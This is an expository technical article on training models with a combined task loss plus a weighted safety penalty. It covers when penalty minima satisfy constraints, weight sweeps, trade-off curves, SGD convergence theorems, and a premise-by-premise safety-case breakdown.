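# Convergence and constraint satisfaction when training on combined safety and task losses

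## Task loss, safety loss and constraint

Training on a combined loss is a common way to build a machine-learning model that has to do a job well and stay within a safety limit. The developer writes one formula that scores how badly the model does the job and another that scores how unsafely it behaves, multiplies the second by a fixed weight, and adds the two. An algorithm then adjusts the model until the total is low. This requires almost nothing beyond what ordinary training already uses. Concluding that the model is safe because the combined loss went down depends on several separate claims, some from optimisation theory, some from statistics, and the rest about how models behave once people use them.

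### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ, that determine its output for each input. A language model takes a text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software uses these probabilities to build up an answer. A network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million parameters, and today's large language models have far more.

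A loss is a number that measures how bad the outputs are, so lower is better. With n training examples, each contributing its own loss ℓᵢ(θ), the training loss is the average:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

In the standard review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) distinguish this average from the average over the whole population, meaning the full distribution from which the examples came. Developers want to lower the population average, but nobody has the whole population, so training lowers the average over the examples instead.

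The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased a little. A gradient step moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

θ ← θ − α · ∇L(θ)

The factor α is the step size. For a model with a single parameter θ and the loss (θ−2)², the slope is 2(θ−2). If training starts at θ = 0 with α = 0.1, the slope is −4 and the first step moves θ to 0.4. The next three steps move it to 0.72, 0.976 and about 1.18, each closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 2. At θ = 2 the slope is zero, so θ stops changing. A point where the slope is zero is called a stationary point, and in this example it is also where the loss is lowest. A stationary point of a neural network's loss may not be the lowest point, because the loss is non-convex (roughly, it has many dips instead of a single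 bowl). Bottou and colleagues describe finding the lowest point of such a loss as intractable.

Computing the full gradient means going through every training example for the sake of one step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids this. In its simplest form it picks one example at random, computes the gradient of that example's loss alone, takes a step, and picks again. The usual practical version draws a small random group of examples, a minibatch S, and steps along the average of their gradients:

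θ ← θ − (α/|S|) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the examples i in S

The review gives redundancy in the training data as a reason to prefer SGD. Suppose the training set consists of ten copies of a smaller set. Each full-gradient step then takes ten times as much computation to get the same information, while an SGD step takes the same amount as before. Real data sets rarely contain exact copies, but many contain a lot of near-duplicates.

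SGD updates are noisy, so a single step can raise the training loss. This happens because the gradient on one minibatch may point in a different direction from the gradient on the rest of the data. The noise hardly matters far from the minimum, where the gradients of nearly all examples point the same way. Near the minimum they point in different directions, and the parameters keep fluctuating unless the step size shrinks during training.

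### Adding a safety loss

Suppose a company is training an assistant to answer questions from the public. The task loss, L_task, is low when the answers are helpful. The company also requires that at most 1 in 1,000 answers to requests for dangerous information be harmful.

The rule is a constraint, a requirement that a measured quantity stay at or below a stated level. Here the quantity is the rate of harmful answers, H(θ), and the level is 0.001. Written as a problem for an optimiser:

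minimise L_task(θ) subject to H(θ) ≤ 0.001

Parameters that satisfy every constraint are feasible. Suppose the rate of harmful answers must not exceed a level of 0.001. If the model answers harmfully 3 times in 1,000, its parameters are infeasible and the violation is 0.002, the amount by which the rate exceeds the level. If it answers harmfully once in 2,000 times, it satisfies this constraint with a slack of 0.0005.

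Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, formulate this kind of problem in general terms, with a separate data distribution for each constraint. That suits the example, since helpfulness matters over all requests and the harm rate only over the dangerous ones. Their framework also allows for infeasible problems, in which no parameters satisfy every constraint at once and more training cannot help. They insist that meeting the constraints comes first, because a classifier that has to be fair has no practical use until it meets the fairness requirement, however accurate it is.

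Not every safety-related quantity should be a constraint. The company might prefer that its assistant add fewer needless warnings without having a threshold in mind, and a constraint would then impose one that the problem doesn't have. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) treat deciding whether a quantity is a preference or a non-negotiable requirement as the first step.

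The harm rate is hard to train on directly because no one has a formula for harm, and because a count changes in jumps. Bottou and colleagues describe the second problem for ordinary text classification, where developers replace the count of errors with a smooth function whose slope can guide training. Such a replacement is called a surrogate loss. For the assistant, it might be a score between 0 and 1 from a second model trained to imitate human judgements of harm. The safety loss, L_safe, is the average of this score over the dangerous requests.

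The combined loss is then

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_safe(θ)

where λ is the penalty weight, a fixed number that the developer chooses before training. The gradient of the sum is the gradient of the task loss plus λ times the gradient of the safety loss, so SGD runs exactly as before, on minibatches that mix ordinary requests with dangerous ones. Ramirez and colleagues put the popularity of the method down to this: it produces a single number for standard software to minimise, it works for anything differentiable, and each step costs about as much as a step without the extra term.

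However, the formula no longer contains the level 0.001. Instead, λ sets an exchange rate between the two losses. With λ = 10, a parameter change that raises the safety loss by 0.001 lowers the total if it cuts the task loss by more than 0.01. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a language model that must never give an unsafe response may end up giving a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness. Choosing λ well does not always restore the level, and some methods adjust λ during training instead of fixing it.

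OpenAI used a related design to train GPT-5, a production system. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards answers with higher rewards. (A reward is a loss with the sign reversed.) One grading model scores an answer's helpfulness h between 0 and 1, another scores its compliance with the safety policy s on the same scale, and the reward is the product, h · s. Unlike a weighted sum, this product gives no reward to a severe violation, which has s = 0, however helpful the answer. At intermediate scores, greater helpfulness can still offset lower safety. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 gets the same reward, 0.6, as a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6. The formula does not specify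 a permitted rate of unsafe answers.

Yuan and colleagues had to measure separately how often the trained models gave unsafe answers. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, generated four answers to each, and had a reasoning model label every answer safe or unsafe. The reported safety result therefore came from these binary labels rather than from the graded score that training optimized.

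### Converged, feasible, safe

The test case for the theory uses the loss (θ−2)² from the gradient example as the task loss and adds the requirement θ ≤ 1. The constrained quantity is θ itself, and the level is 1. For example, θ could represent the amount of technical detail in the assistant's answers, where 2 serves users best and the safety policy permits at most 1. The task loss reaches its minimum of zero at θ = 2, which violates the requirement by 2 − 1 = 1.

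The same small example shows the difference between convergence and feasibility, which people often confuse. When training uses the task loss alone, the steps shrink and θ converges to 2, which is infeasible. If the developer had stopped after the third step, at θ = 0.976, the parameter would have been feasible even though training had not converged. A flat loss curve at the end of a run is therefore evidence that training has converged, but the developer has to check the constrained quantity to learn whether the constraint holds. Chamon and colleagues note that, for neural networks in general, gradient descent can sometimes get a non-convex loss close to its minimum, but that does not guarantee feasibility.

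Satisfying the safety constraint doesn't guarantee that the deployed model is safe, partly because feasibility is always relative to some data. The company can compute the harm rate on its own list of dangerous requests, but the rate over the population depends on a distribution that nobody knows. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the gap with a classifier that has zero training error because it memorises its training examples, but answers arbitrarily on everything else. A safety version would be an assistant that refuses the dangerous requests on the company's list, word for word, and no others.

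OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment it might meet. The company therefore relies on proxies, and it treats how well these carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. Safety in deployment also depends on factors outside the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate reviews of models and safeguards for research, internal use and public release. At the research stage, the company relies on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) because it cannot yet fully depend on the model's own disposition to behave as intended. A good enough sandbox can make a model that violates the safety constraint tolerable for a while. Even a model that satisfied the constraint on every training example can do damage if someone gives it access to systems that its training never covered.

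### The argument as a list of premises

Engineers in other safety-critical industries write such reasoning out in full in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers are starting to adopt this practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

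*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a close model here. It considers a system that learns by debating a copy of itself before a judge, and reduces the case for the system's safety to four claims: training has come close to the best possible play; at that point the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps that fraction small during deployment; and the setting can tolerate that many mistakes. The researchers do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this form, and they use the sketch to find out what is missing.

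"We trained on safety, so the model is safe" can be taken apart in the same way. For a model with a combined loss, the full argument runs:

1. The minimum of the combined loss is feasible: the parameters that make the sum lowest on the training data also satisfy the constraint there.
2. Training reaches that minimum, or gets close enough for the constraint to hold.
3. Satisfaction carries over from the training examples to new data from the same population.
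4. The safety loss measures the requirement, so that a low value means the behaviour the developer wanted, and it does so on every input where the requirement demands that and not just on average.
5. Where many different models have equally low loss, training selects one that is safe.
6. Later training, by the developer or by anyone else who can alter the parameters, preserves the safety.
7. The inputs and situations of deployment resemble those of training.

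Therefore the deployed model is safe.

Premises 1 and 2 concern only the training loss and the algorithm, so one can examine them without knowing what the model is for. A developer can also do without them by measuring the finished model's harm rate on the training requests. If the rate is below 0.001, the model is feasible on those requests, regardless of how the optimiser behaved. No measurement on the training requests can replace the other five premises.

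Premise 5 adds to premise 4 by covering a case that the loss cannot detect. Two assistants could refuse every dangerous request in the training set, one because the requests are dangerous and the other because they happen to share a certain phrasing. Their losses would be identical, but they would respond differently to the first dangerous request phrased another way.

If a premise fails, the model may still be safe, through luck or a safeguard the argument leaves out, but the developer has lost this reason for thinking so. The premises also don't establish that the company's limit is low enough. Whether 1 harmful answer in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how much harm one answer can do and how many people are asking, which is why Buhl and colleagues treat the setting's tolerance for harmful answers as a separate claim. At a million dangerous requests a day, a model that exactly meets the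 limit gives a thousand harmful answers.

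## Whether the minimum of a combined loss satisfies the constraint

Suppose training has found the exact minimum of the combined loss, so only premise 1 is in question. Whether that minimum satisfies the constraint depends on how low the combined loss is there and on the form of the safety term.

### When the total is close to zero

The favourable case takes one line of algebra. If neither loss can be negative and the total L_task + λ · L_safe is at most ε, then λ · L_safe is at most ε too, so

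L_safe ≤ ε/λ

With ε = 0.01 and a penalty weight of 10, the safety loss is at most 0.001.

How much unsafe behavior an average safety loss of at most 0.001 allows depends on how the loss is defined. Suppose there are 10,000 safety examples, each pairing a dangerous request with a safe answer, and the loss on each is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the safe answer. For simplicity, suppose also that every other answer is unsafe. If the model gives unsafe answers a probability of at least one half on an example, the loss on that example is at least −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. The total loss over all the examples is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, so there can be at most 14 such examples (14 × 0.693 ≈ 9.7, while 15 × 0.693 ≈ 10.4).

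If the software always outputs the more probable answer, this allows 14 harmful answers in 10,000, slightly more than the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. If it instead draws answers at random according to their probabilities, the expected harm rate on these requests is at most 0.001, which meets the limit, because the probability of an unsafe answer, 1 − p, never exceeds −ln p.

Language models don't get near a total of 0.01, because their task loss is a log loss on the next piece of text, and text is partly unpredictable. If half the people who write "my favourite colour is" continue with "blue" and half with "green", the best possible model gives each word a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.693 every time. Memorising the training set doesn't remove this loss entirely, because the model has to predict the first word of each document before seeing any of it, and different documents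 start differently. With a total of 2, the same bound allows a safety loss of 0.2, or failures on as many as 2,885 of the 10,000 examples, which makes it useless as a guarantee.

The total loss also stays above zero when the terms conflict. If the task data contain a full answer to some request and the safety data contain a refusal of the same request, no model can give both a probability of 1. Similarly, in the example of (θ−2)² with the requirement θ ≤ 1, no value of θ meets the requirement and brings the task loss to zero.

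A version of the bound survives a positive minimum. Let θ₀ be parameters with a safety loss of zero, if any exist, and let θ* be the minimum of the combined loss. The total at θ* cannot exceed the total at θ₀, which gives

L_safe(θ*) ≤ [L_task(θ₀) − L_task(θ*)] / λ

The bracketed term is how much the task loss must rise to achieve perfect safety. The unpredictability of text adds the same amount to both task losses, so it cancels out. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization* (2006), uses the same comparison to bound the squared violation of a constraint. However, developers rarely know how large the rise is, and at any finite weight the bound only guarantees that the safety loss is small.

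### Penalties on the violation

A developer who has a level in mind can build it into the safety term by penalising only the violation. The usual smooth choice is the square. For the requirement θ ≤ 1, the combined loss is (θ−2)² when θ is at most 1, and (θ−2)² + λ(θ−1)² above that. Setting the slope above 1 to zero gives

2(θ−2) + 2λ(θ−1) = 0, so θ = (2+λ)/(1+λ)

The minimum is at 1.5 for λ = 1, 1.1 for λ = 9 and 1.01 for λ = 99. It violates the constraint by 1/(1+λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite weight λ gives a minimum that satisfies the constraint.

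*The Unified Separation Condition* (Abbasov, 2026) traces this violation to the slope of the penalty at the boundary. A squared penalty has zero slope there, while the task loss at θ = 1 is still falling at a rate of 2, so a small enough step over the limit always lowers the combined loss.

Very large weights can make training unstable or slow. Nocedal and Wright explain that the penalty makes the loss extremely steep in some directions and leaves it gentle in others. With λ = 999 in the example, gradient steps on θ diverge unless the step size is below 0.001. At that step size, a parameter that affects only the task, with a loss as gently curved as (θ−2)², closes just 0.2% of its remaining distance to the minimum per step, compared with 20% at a step size of 0.1. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports the problem in neural networks for image processing.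 In preliminary experiments, the squared penalty was less stable than a linear one, and small violations often required very large weights.

A simple fix is to start the penalty below the real limit. With λ = 9 and a penalty that starts at θ = 8/9, the minimum is exactly at the limit, θ = 1. But the right margin depends on how steep the task loss is at the boundary, which nobody knows in advance outside toy examples.

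If the penalty is instead linear in the violation, λ · max(0, θ−1), the slope of the total loss just above θ = 1 is −2 + λ. For λ below 2 this slope is negative, and the minimum is at θ = 2 − λ/2, which is infeasible. For λ of 2 or more, the total loss falls until θ reaches 1 and rises after it, so the minimum is exactly at 1. Raising λ to 100 doesn't move the minimum, because the penalty is zero throughout the feasible region. A penalty is called exact if, as here, a large enough finite λ makes the minimum of the total loss the same as the constrained minimum.

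The penalty is exact because its slope jumps from 0 to λ at θ = 1, so a finite weight can outweigh the slope of the task loss at the boundary. The threshold of 2 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable task loss falls when the limit is relaxed slightly. Nocedal and Wright give the general theorem that, under standard conditions, a strict local solution of the constrained problem is a local minimum of the linearly penalised loss whenever the weight exceeds the largest multiplier.

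Abbasov's condition for exactness requires the slope of the violation to stay bounded away from zero everywhere just outside the feasible region. The choice of violation score can make this condition fail. A score of (θ−1)² above the limit expresses the same requirement as a score of θ−1, but a linear penalty on (θ−1)² is the squared penalty. A harm classifier whose output barely changes near the permitted level would cause the same problem.

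When the constraint limits a rate, the violation is the excess of the overall harm rate over the limit, here 0.001, but each training step uses only a minibatch. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 2,000, which satisfies the constraint, and each minibatch has 100 dangerous requests. About one minibatch in twenty then contains a harmful answer, and its rate of 0.01 exceeds the limit by 0.009. The average penalty over minibatches is therefore positive even though the constraint holds, so a developer who penalises each minibatch separately is minimising a different function from the one in the theorem.

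### A fixed weight on the quantity itself

The plain combined loss does not include the limit, so it adds λ times the safety quantity whether or not that quantity is within the limit. In the example, the loss is (θ−2)² + λθ, which has its minimum at θ = 2 − λ/2.

| Penalty weight λ | Minimum with squared violation | Minimum with linear violation | Minimum with λ · θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
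| 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1 | −2.5 |

Only λ = 2 meets the limit in the last column exactly. Smaller weights violate the requirement, while larger ones satisfy it by more than necessary, with a task loss that rises as the weight increases. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that, for convex problems, if the constrained optimum has a Lagrange multiplier, using that multiplier as the fixed weight makes the optimum a minimum of the combined loss.

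They also prove that without convexity there may be no such weight. Their example has one parameter x between 0 and π/2, a task loss cos x and a constraint sin x ≤ r, where the level r is between 0 and 1. On this interval the sine rises and the cosine falls, so the best feasible choice is the largest x the constraint permits, x = arcsin r. For r = 0.5 this is x = π/6, with a task loss of about 0.866.

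The weighted sum is cos x + λ sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is negative all the way from 0 up to π/2, so the function is strictly concave, shaped like a hill. The lowest point of a hill over an interval is at one of the ends. At x = 0 the sum equals 1, and at x = π/2 it equals λ. Hence:

- for λ below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 breaks the constraint;
- for λ above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x = 0 and the task loss is 1, the worst possible;
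- for λ = 1, both ends are minima.

No weight λ puts the minimum of the combined loss at arcsin r. When r = 0.5, setting λ to the Lagrange multiplier, about 0.577, makes the slope of the combined loss zero at arcsin r = π/6, but that point is a maximum.

The proof doesn't cover penalties on the violation, and Ramirez and colleagues exclude those from their criticism. A linear penalty solves this example. With r = 0.5, the loss cos x + λ · max(0, sin x − 0.5) is 0.866 at π/6 and 0.5λ at π/2, and its global minimum is at π/6 once λ exceeds 1.732. Weights between 0.577 and 1.732 make π/6 a local minimum while the global one remains at π/2, so an infeasible point elsewhere can still have a lower loss when the weight is above the theorem's multiplier threshold. Methods that adjust the weight during training can also find the optimum, given suitable damping.

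### The shape of the trade-off curve

A plot shows why one example has a working weight and the other has none. Each choice of parameters is a point, with the safety quantity on the horizontal axis and the task loss on the vertical axis. The points where neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front.

All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose steepness is λ. Minimising the sum slides this line down and to the left until it touches the achievable points for the last time. For (θ−2)², the curve bends towards the corner where both losses are low, so the line ends up tangent to it, and a different steepness gives a different point of contact. At the level 1 the curve has a slope of −2, so the weight is 2. For cos x and sin x, the curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from that corner, so the line can last touch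 it only at its ends. A constraint is a vertical line at the permitted level, and the solution is the lowest achievable point on or to the left of it. A constraint can therefore select any point on the curve, whatever the curve's shape.

*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reproduced the effect numerically and reports that 100 runs of the weighted-sum method on a problem with a bulging curve gave only extreme solutions. According to *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), even two-layer linear networks can have such a curve, which puts some optimal trade-offs out of reach of every weighted sum.

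It is less clear whether the curve bulges for language models. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that it does, because a model's average rewards depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way. They trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and found that changing the weights during training often gave better trade-offs than keeping them fixed. However, they tested only three fixed settings of the weights, and a fixed-weight run can fall short because training stopped early or went badly. The result therefore doesn't establish that every fixed setting would have missed those trade-offs.

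There is also good reason to expect less of a bulge. Suppose one model is helpful but often harmful and another is harmless but useless. Tossing a coin for each request to decide which one answers gives a harm rate and an average helpfulness halfway between theirs. If a single model can imitate the coin toss, every point on the straight line between two achievable points is achievable, and the curve cannot bulge. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses a stronger result of this kind for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is common for language models. The problem is non-convex in the model's choice probabilities, but it becomes strongly convex when rewritten in terms of how often the model takes each action in each situation, so every point on the curve can be reached with some weight.

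The proof assumes that training can freely set every probability in a finite table, which isn't true of a neural network, because its parameters affect many answers at once. A large network seems likely to come closer to meeting this assumption than a small one, but this is a guess, since nobody has traced the full trade-off curve. Jiang and colleagues show that even where the theorem applies, evenly spaced weights generally produce unevenly spaced trade-offs, with long stretches of the curve falling between two neighbouring weights.

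### What happens in weight sweeps

An older example comes from SafeLife, a set of grid-world tasks in which an agent has to do a job without damaging the patterns around it. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with different fixed penalties on side effects. In the pattern-removal task, changing the penalty weight made little difference while it was small. From about 0.35 upwards, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to near zero because the agents had mostly stopped doing the job.

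A bulging curve can explain at most part of this result, which resembles the jump from one end of the quarter circle to the other. Between the two regimes, performance had fallen but safety had not improved. That is impossible at an exact minimum, because a higher safety weight can make the task loss worse only if it also lowers the safety loss. So at least some of those runs had not found the minimum. The other two tasks had different results. In pattern creation, every agent in the sweep scored worse than one that did nothing. In navigation, larger penalties reduced side effects but never produced reliably safe behaviour.

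Ramirez and colleagues measured how much searching it takes to find a usable weight. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Five further runs, each halving the remaining interval on a logarithmic scale, brought the total to seven and ended at a weight of 0.221 with 50.5% active, which they accepted as within a percentage point of the target. Finding the exact weight matters when deactivating more connections than required noticeably lowers accuracy. Here, training accuracy stayed between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so a developer who took the weight of 1 would have met the limit in one run with almost no visible loss of accuracy.

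In their second experiment, satisfying the constraint lowers accuracy. A linear classifier had to separate 400 points, half from each class, while giving one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, from 0 to 100, gave an average of 70%. At a weight of 1, the average was 54% and accuracy was 99.5%. At the next weight, 2.15, the average was 75% and accuracy was 74%. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training, reached 70% with 84% accuracy for 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid. Its weight settled at 1.83, between those two fixed weights, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a fixed weight that works. The experiment therefore shows that the range of usable weights is narrow but, unlike the cosine example, not that it is empty.

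### Penalties against constraints

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that fixed weighted sums are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Part of their argument is more about accountability than mathematics. Raising a permitted harm rate from 0.001 to 0.002 is a visible decision that someone can contest, while lowering a penalty weight has a similar effect but looks like routine tuning.

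The case for fixed weights is strongest when neither loss has to meet a set limit. Any point on the trade-off curve may then be acceptable, and the minimum of a weighted sum with positive weights always lies on that curve. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared a sweep of fixed weights with several algorithms that rebalance the tasks during training, using models trained to translate English into two languages at once. None of the algorithms beat the trade-off curve from the fixed weights, and some gains reported in earlier papers disappeared once the fixed-weight baseline was properly tuned. Because these algorithms were built to balance tasks rather than satisfy constraints, the study supports fixed weights for finding good trade-offs but leaves open how well they meet a stated limit.

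Fixed weights also keep the training software simple, and the alternatives can be hard to run. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained methods have to estimate violations from noisy minibatches, that they may oscillate or diverge on non-convex problems, and that damping, the usual fix, adds more settings to tune. They reply that a weighted sum is just as noisy and non-convex, and that it moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. In their two experiments, the constrained methods added about 5% and under 2% to the computing time per run.

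Some recent evidence suggests that adding a constraint term to the loss does not ensure that the trained network satisfies the constraint. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) trained small networks to fit noisy data with a curve that must never slope downwards, and checked each network at 10,000 points. With a linear penalty on violations, weighted according to the worst violation during training, only 2 of 100 runs had no violations. A plain Lagrangian method also produced 2 runs without violations, but the violations in the other runs were larger. An augmented version, which adds a squared penalty, produced 73. The researchers attribute the failures to drift, because the penalty stops influencing training once the curve complies, and later steps can make the curve violate the constraint again. Their own method, which trains a second network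 to supply a compliant target, succeeded in all 100 runs but fit the data slightly less well than the linear penalty did.

The penalty's failures were slight. On average, about 0.6% of the points violated the constraint, and the worst downward slope in a run averaged about 0.0003. Even that can be a serious defect in a financial pricing model, one of the uses the researchers have in mind. A company with a harm limit of 1 in 1,000 could allow for an error of that kind by training towards a slightly stricter limit.

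## What stochastic gradient descent is proved to reach

Premise 2 requires training to reach the minimum of the combined loss, or to get close enough for the constraint to hold. For general non-convex losses, the theorems about SGD guarantee only that training passes through a point where the loss is nearly flat. Stronger theorems cover very wide networks that can fit every training example exactly, but current large models don't meet their assumptions.

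### The descent lemma and the convergence rate

The theory assumes a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can change. A loss is β-smooth if its gradients at any two parameter settings differ by at most β times the distance between the settings. The loss (θ−2)² has gradient 2(θ−2), so β = 2.

Suppose the parameters move a distance d in a straight line from θ to θ′. After a distance s, the slope in the direction of travel exceeds its starting value by at most βs. Adding up this excess over the whole distance gives at most βd²/2, which proves the descent lemma:

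L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · (θ′−θ) + (β/2) · ‖θ′−θ‖²

The double bars denote length. Substituting a full gradient step, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), gives

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − α(1 − βα/2) · ‖∇L(θ)‖²

So the loss falls at every step if α is below 2/β and the gradient isn't already zero.

SGD steps along the gradient plus noise. If the noise averages to zero and its squared length averages at most σ², the bound on the expected loss after a step gains an extra term, βα²σ²/2. For α ≤ 1/β, the factor in brackets is at least one half. Adding up the inequalities for T steps cancels all the intermediate losses, and the total fall cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Hence

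average of E‖∇L(θ)‖² over the T steps ≤ 2Δ/(αT) + βασ²

where E denotes the expected value. Larger steps shrink the first term and raise the second. Once T is large enough, the best choice of α is proportional to 1/√T, and the bound becomes 2σ√(2βΔ/T). Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved this rate without assuming convexity. The smallest expected squared gradient cannot exceed the average, so it falls at least as fast as 1/√T.

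For the loss (θ−2)², starting at θ = 0 with σ = 1, the bound is 8/√T. Guaranteeing a squared gradient of 0.01, or a slope of about 0.1, takes 640,000 steps, and halving that slope takes 16 times as many. SGD reaches an expected squared gradient of 0.01 far sooner on this loss, after about 400 steps with a step size of 0.005. The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every smooth loss.

*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that no algorithm can improve the general rate by more than a constant factor. The proof constructs a loss whose parameters form a chain. Each gradient reveals at most one further parameter that has to change, and noise usually hides it. An algorithm has to uncover about βΔ/ε² parameters before the gradient's length falls to ε, and each takes about σ²/ε² attempts, so the total number of gradients is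 proportional to βΔσ²/ε⁴. If the minibatch gradients also change smoothly on average, methods that evaluate the same minibatch at two parameter settings need only about 1/ε³ gradients. These are worst-case rates, and a practical network may be much easier to train.

### What the rate leaves out

The gradient can be near zero while the loss is still high. For example, a network that multiplies its two parameters, a and b, and should output 1 has the loss (ab−1)². At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero but the loss is 1, even though the loss is zero at a = b = 1. The origin is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. SGD often escapes saddle points because its noise pushes the parameters off them. Some theorems guarantee this under further assumptions about the noise and the curvature, but SGD may still end up at a poor local minimum.

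The gradient can also be near zero where the constraint is violated, as it is at the squared penalty's infeasible minimum. In larger models, the task and safety gradients can cancel at such points too.

Developers normally deploy the last iterate, the parameters at the final step, whereas Ghadimi and Lan's guarantee concerns an iterate picked at random from the whole run. The guarantee also holds for the iterate with the smallest gradient, but finding it would require estimating the full gradient at every step. The bound is on an average over many runs, so a single run has up to a 50% chance of exceeding twice the bound. Ghadimi and Lan therefore suggest doing several independent runs and keeping the result with the smallest estimated gradient. With ten runs, the chance that all of them exceed twice the bound is below 0.1%.

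Any comparable bound for the last iterate must depend on the number of parameters. Drori and Shamir (2019) prove this in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, using a curve that is flat at a height of −½ to the left of −1 and flat at ½ to the right of 1. Between them it rises smoothly, with a slope of 1 at zero. Without noise, gradient descent never moves if it starts on either flat part. The final position depends continuously on the starting position, so for any number of steps there is a start from which training ends exactly at zero, where the slope is 1. In such a run, the parameter moves slowly along an almost flat stretch for a long time and is halfway down the slope when training stops. For noisy gradients, they use the same curve along one direction and add so many other directions that the noise along the first is negligible.

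An ordinary run is unlikely to start at such a point, but the example shows that a long plateau in the loss curve does not prove that the parameters have permanently stopped moving.

### How the penalty weight slows training

If the task loss is β₁-smooth and the safety loss is β₂-smooth, the combined loss is β-smooth, with β at most β₁ + λβ₂. The largest step size the theorem allows, 1/β, therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ once the safety term dominates. This is why the squared penalty needed such small steps at a weight of 999.

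The weight also multiplies the noise in the safety gradient, so σ² can grow like λ². The bound guarantees a gradient of length ε after 8βΔσ²/ε⁴ steps. Raising λ from 10 to 100 can therefore increase the number of steps up to 1,000-fold through β and σ² alone, and Δ may grow as well. Dividing the combined loss by λ restores the safety term's original scale, but at λ = 100 it also makes the task gradient 100 times smaller, so the total gradient can be small while the task is still badly learned.

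The theorem doesn't apply to a linear penalty, which has no smoothness constant because its slope jumps at the limit. With a weight of 100, for example, the loss (θ−2)² + 100 · max(0, θ−1) has its minimum at θ = 1, but its slope just above 1 is 98, so a gradient step with step size 0.1 from there moves θ to about −8.8. The task loss then pulls θ back towards 2. After 11 steps θ is above 1 again, and the next step moves it to about −8.7. Training repeats this cycle forever, even without noise. It violates the constraint at only one step in twelve, but the task loss is above 100 each time θ lands near −8.7.

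### When training provably reaches zero loss

Guaranteeing a low loss takes an assumption that rules out bad stationary points. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which Boris Polyak introduced in 1963, requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its lowest value L*. For some μ > 0 and all θ,

½ · ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ · (L(θ) − L*)

At a stationary point the left side is zero, so the loss must equal L*. The convergence proof takes two lines, which Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) give in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. By the descent lemma, a gradient step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2β). By the PL inequality, this is at least μ/β times the excess L(θ) − L*. After k steps, therefore,

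L(θₖ) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/β)ᵏ · (L(θ₀) − L*)

Optimisation theorists call this a linear rate, although the excess loss falls exponentially. The loss need not be convex. For example, Karimi and colleagues give the non-convex function x² + 3 sin² x, which satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Its smoothness constant is 8, so each step removes at least 1/256 of the excess, and about 180 steps are enough to halve it.

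When L* = 0, this result establishes the first two premises. The safety loss after k steps is at most (1 − μ/β)ᵏ · L(θ₀)/λ, by the same algebra that gave the bound ε/λ. Minibatch noise doesn't invalidate the conclusion, because at zero training loss each example's loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero.

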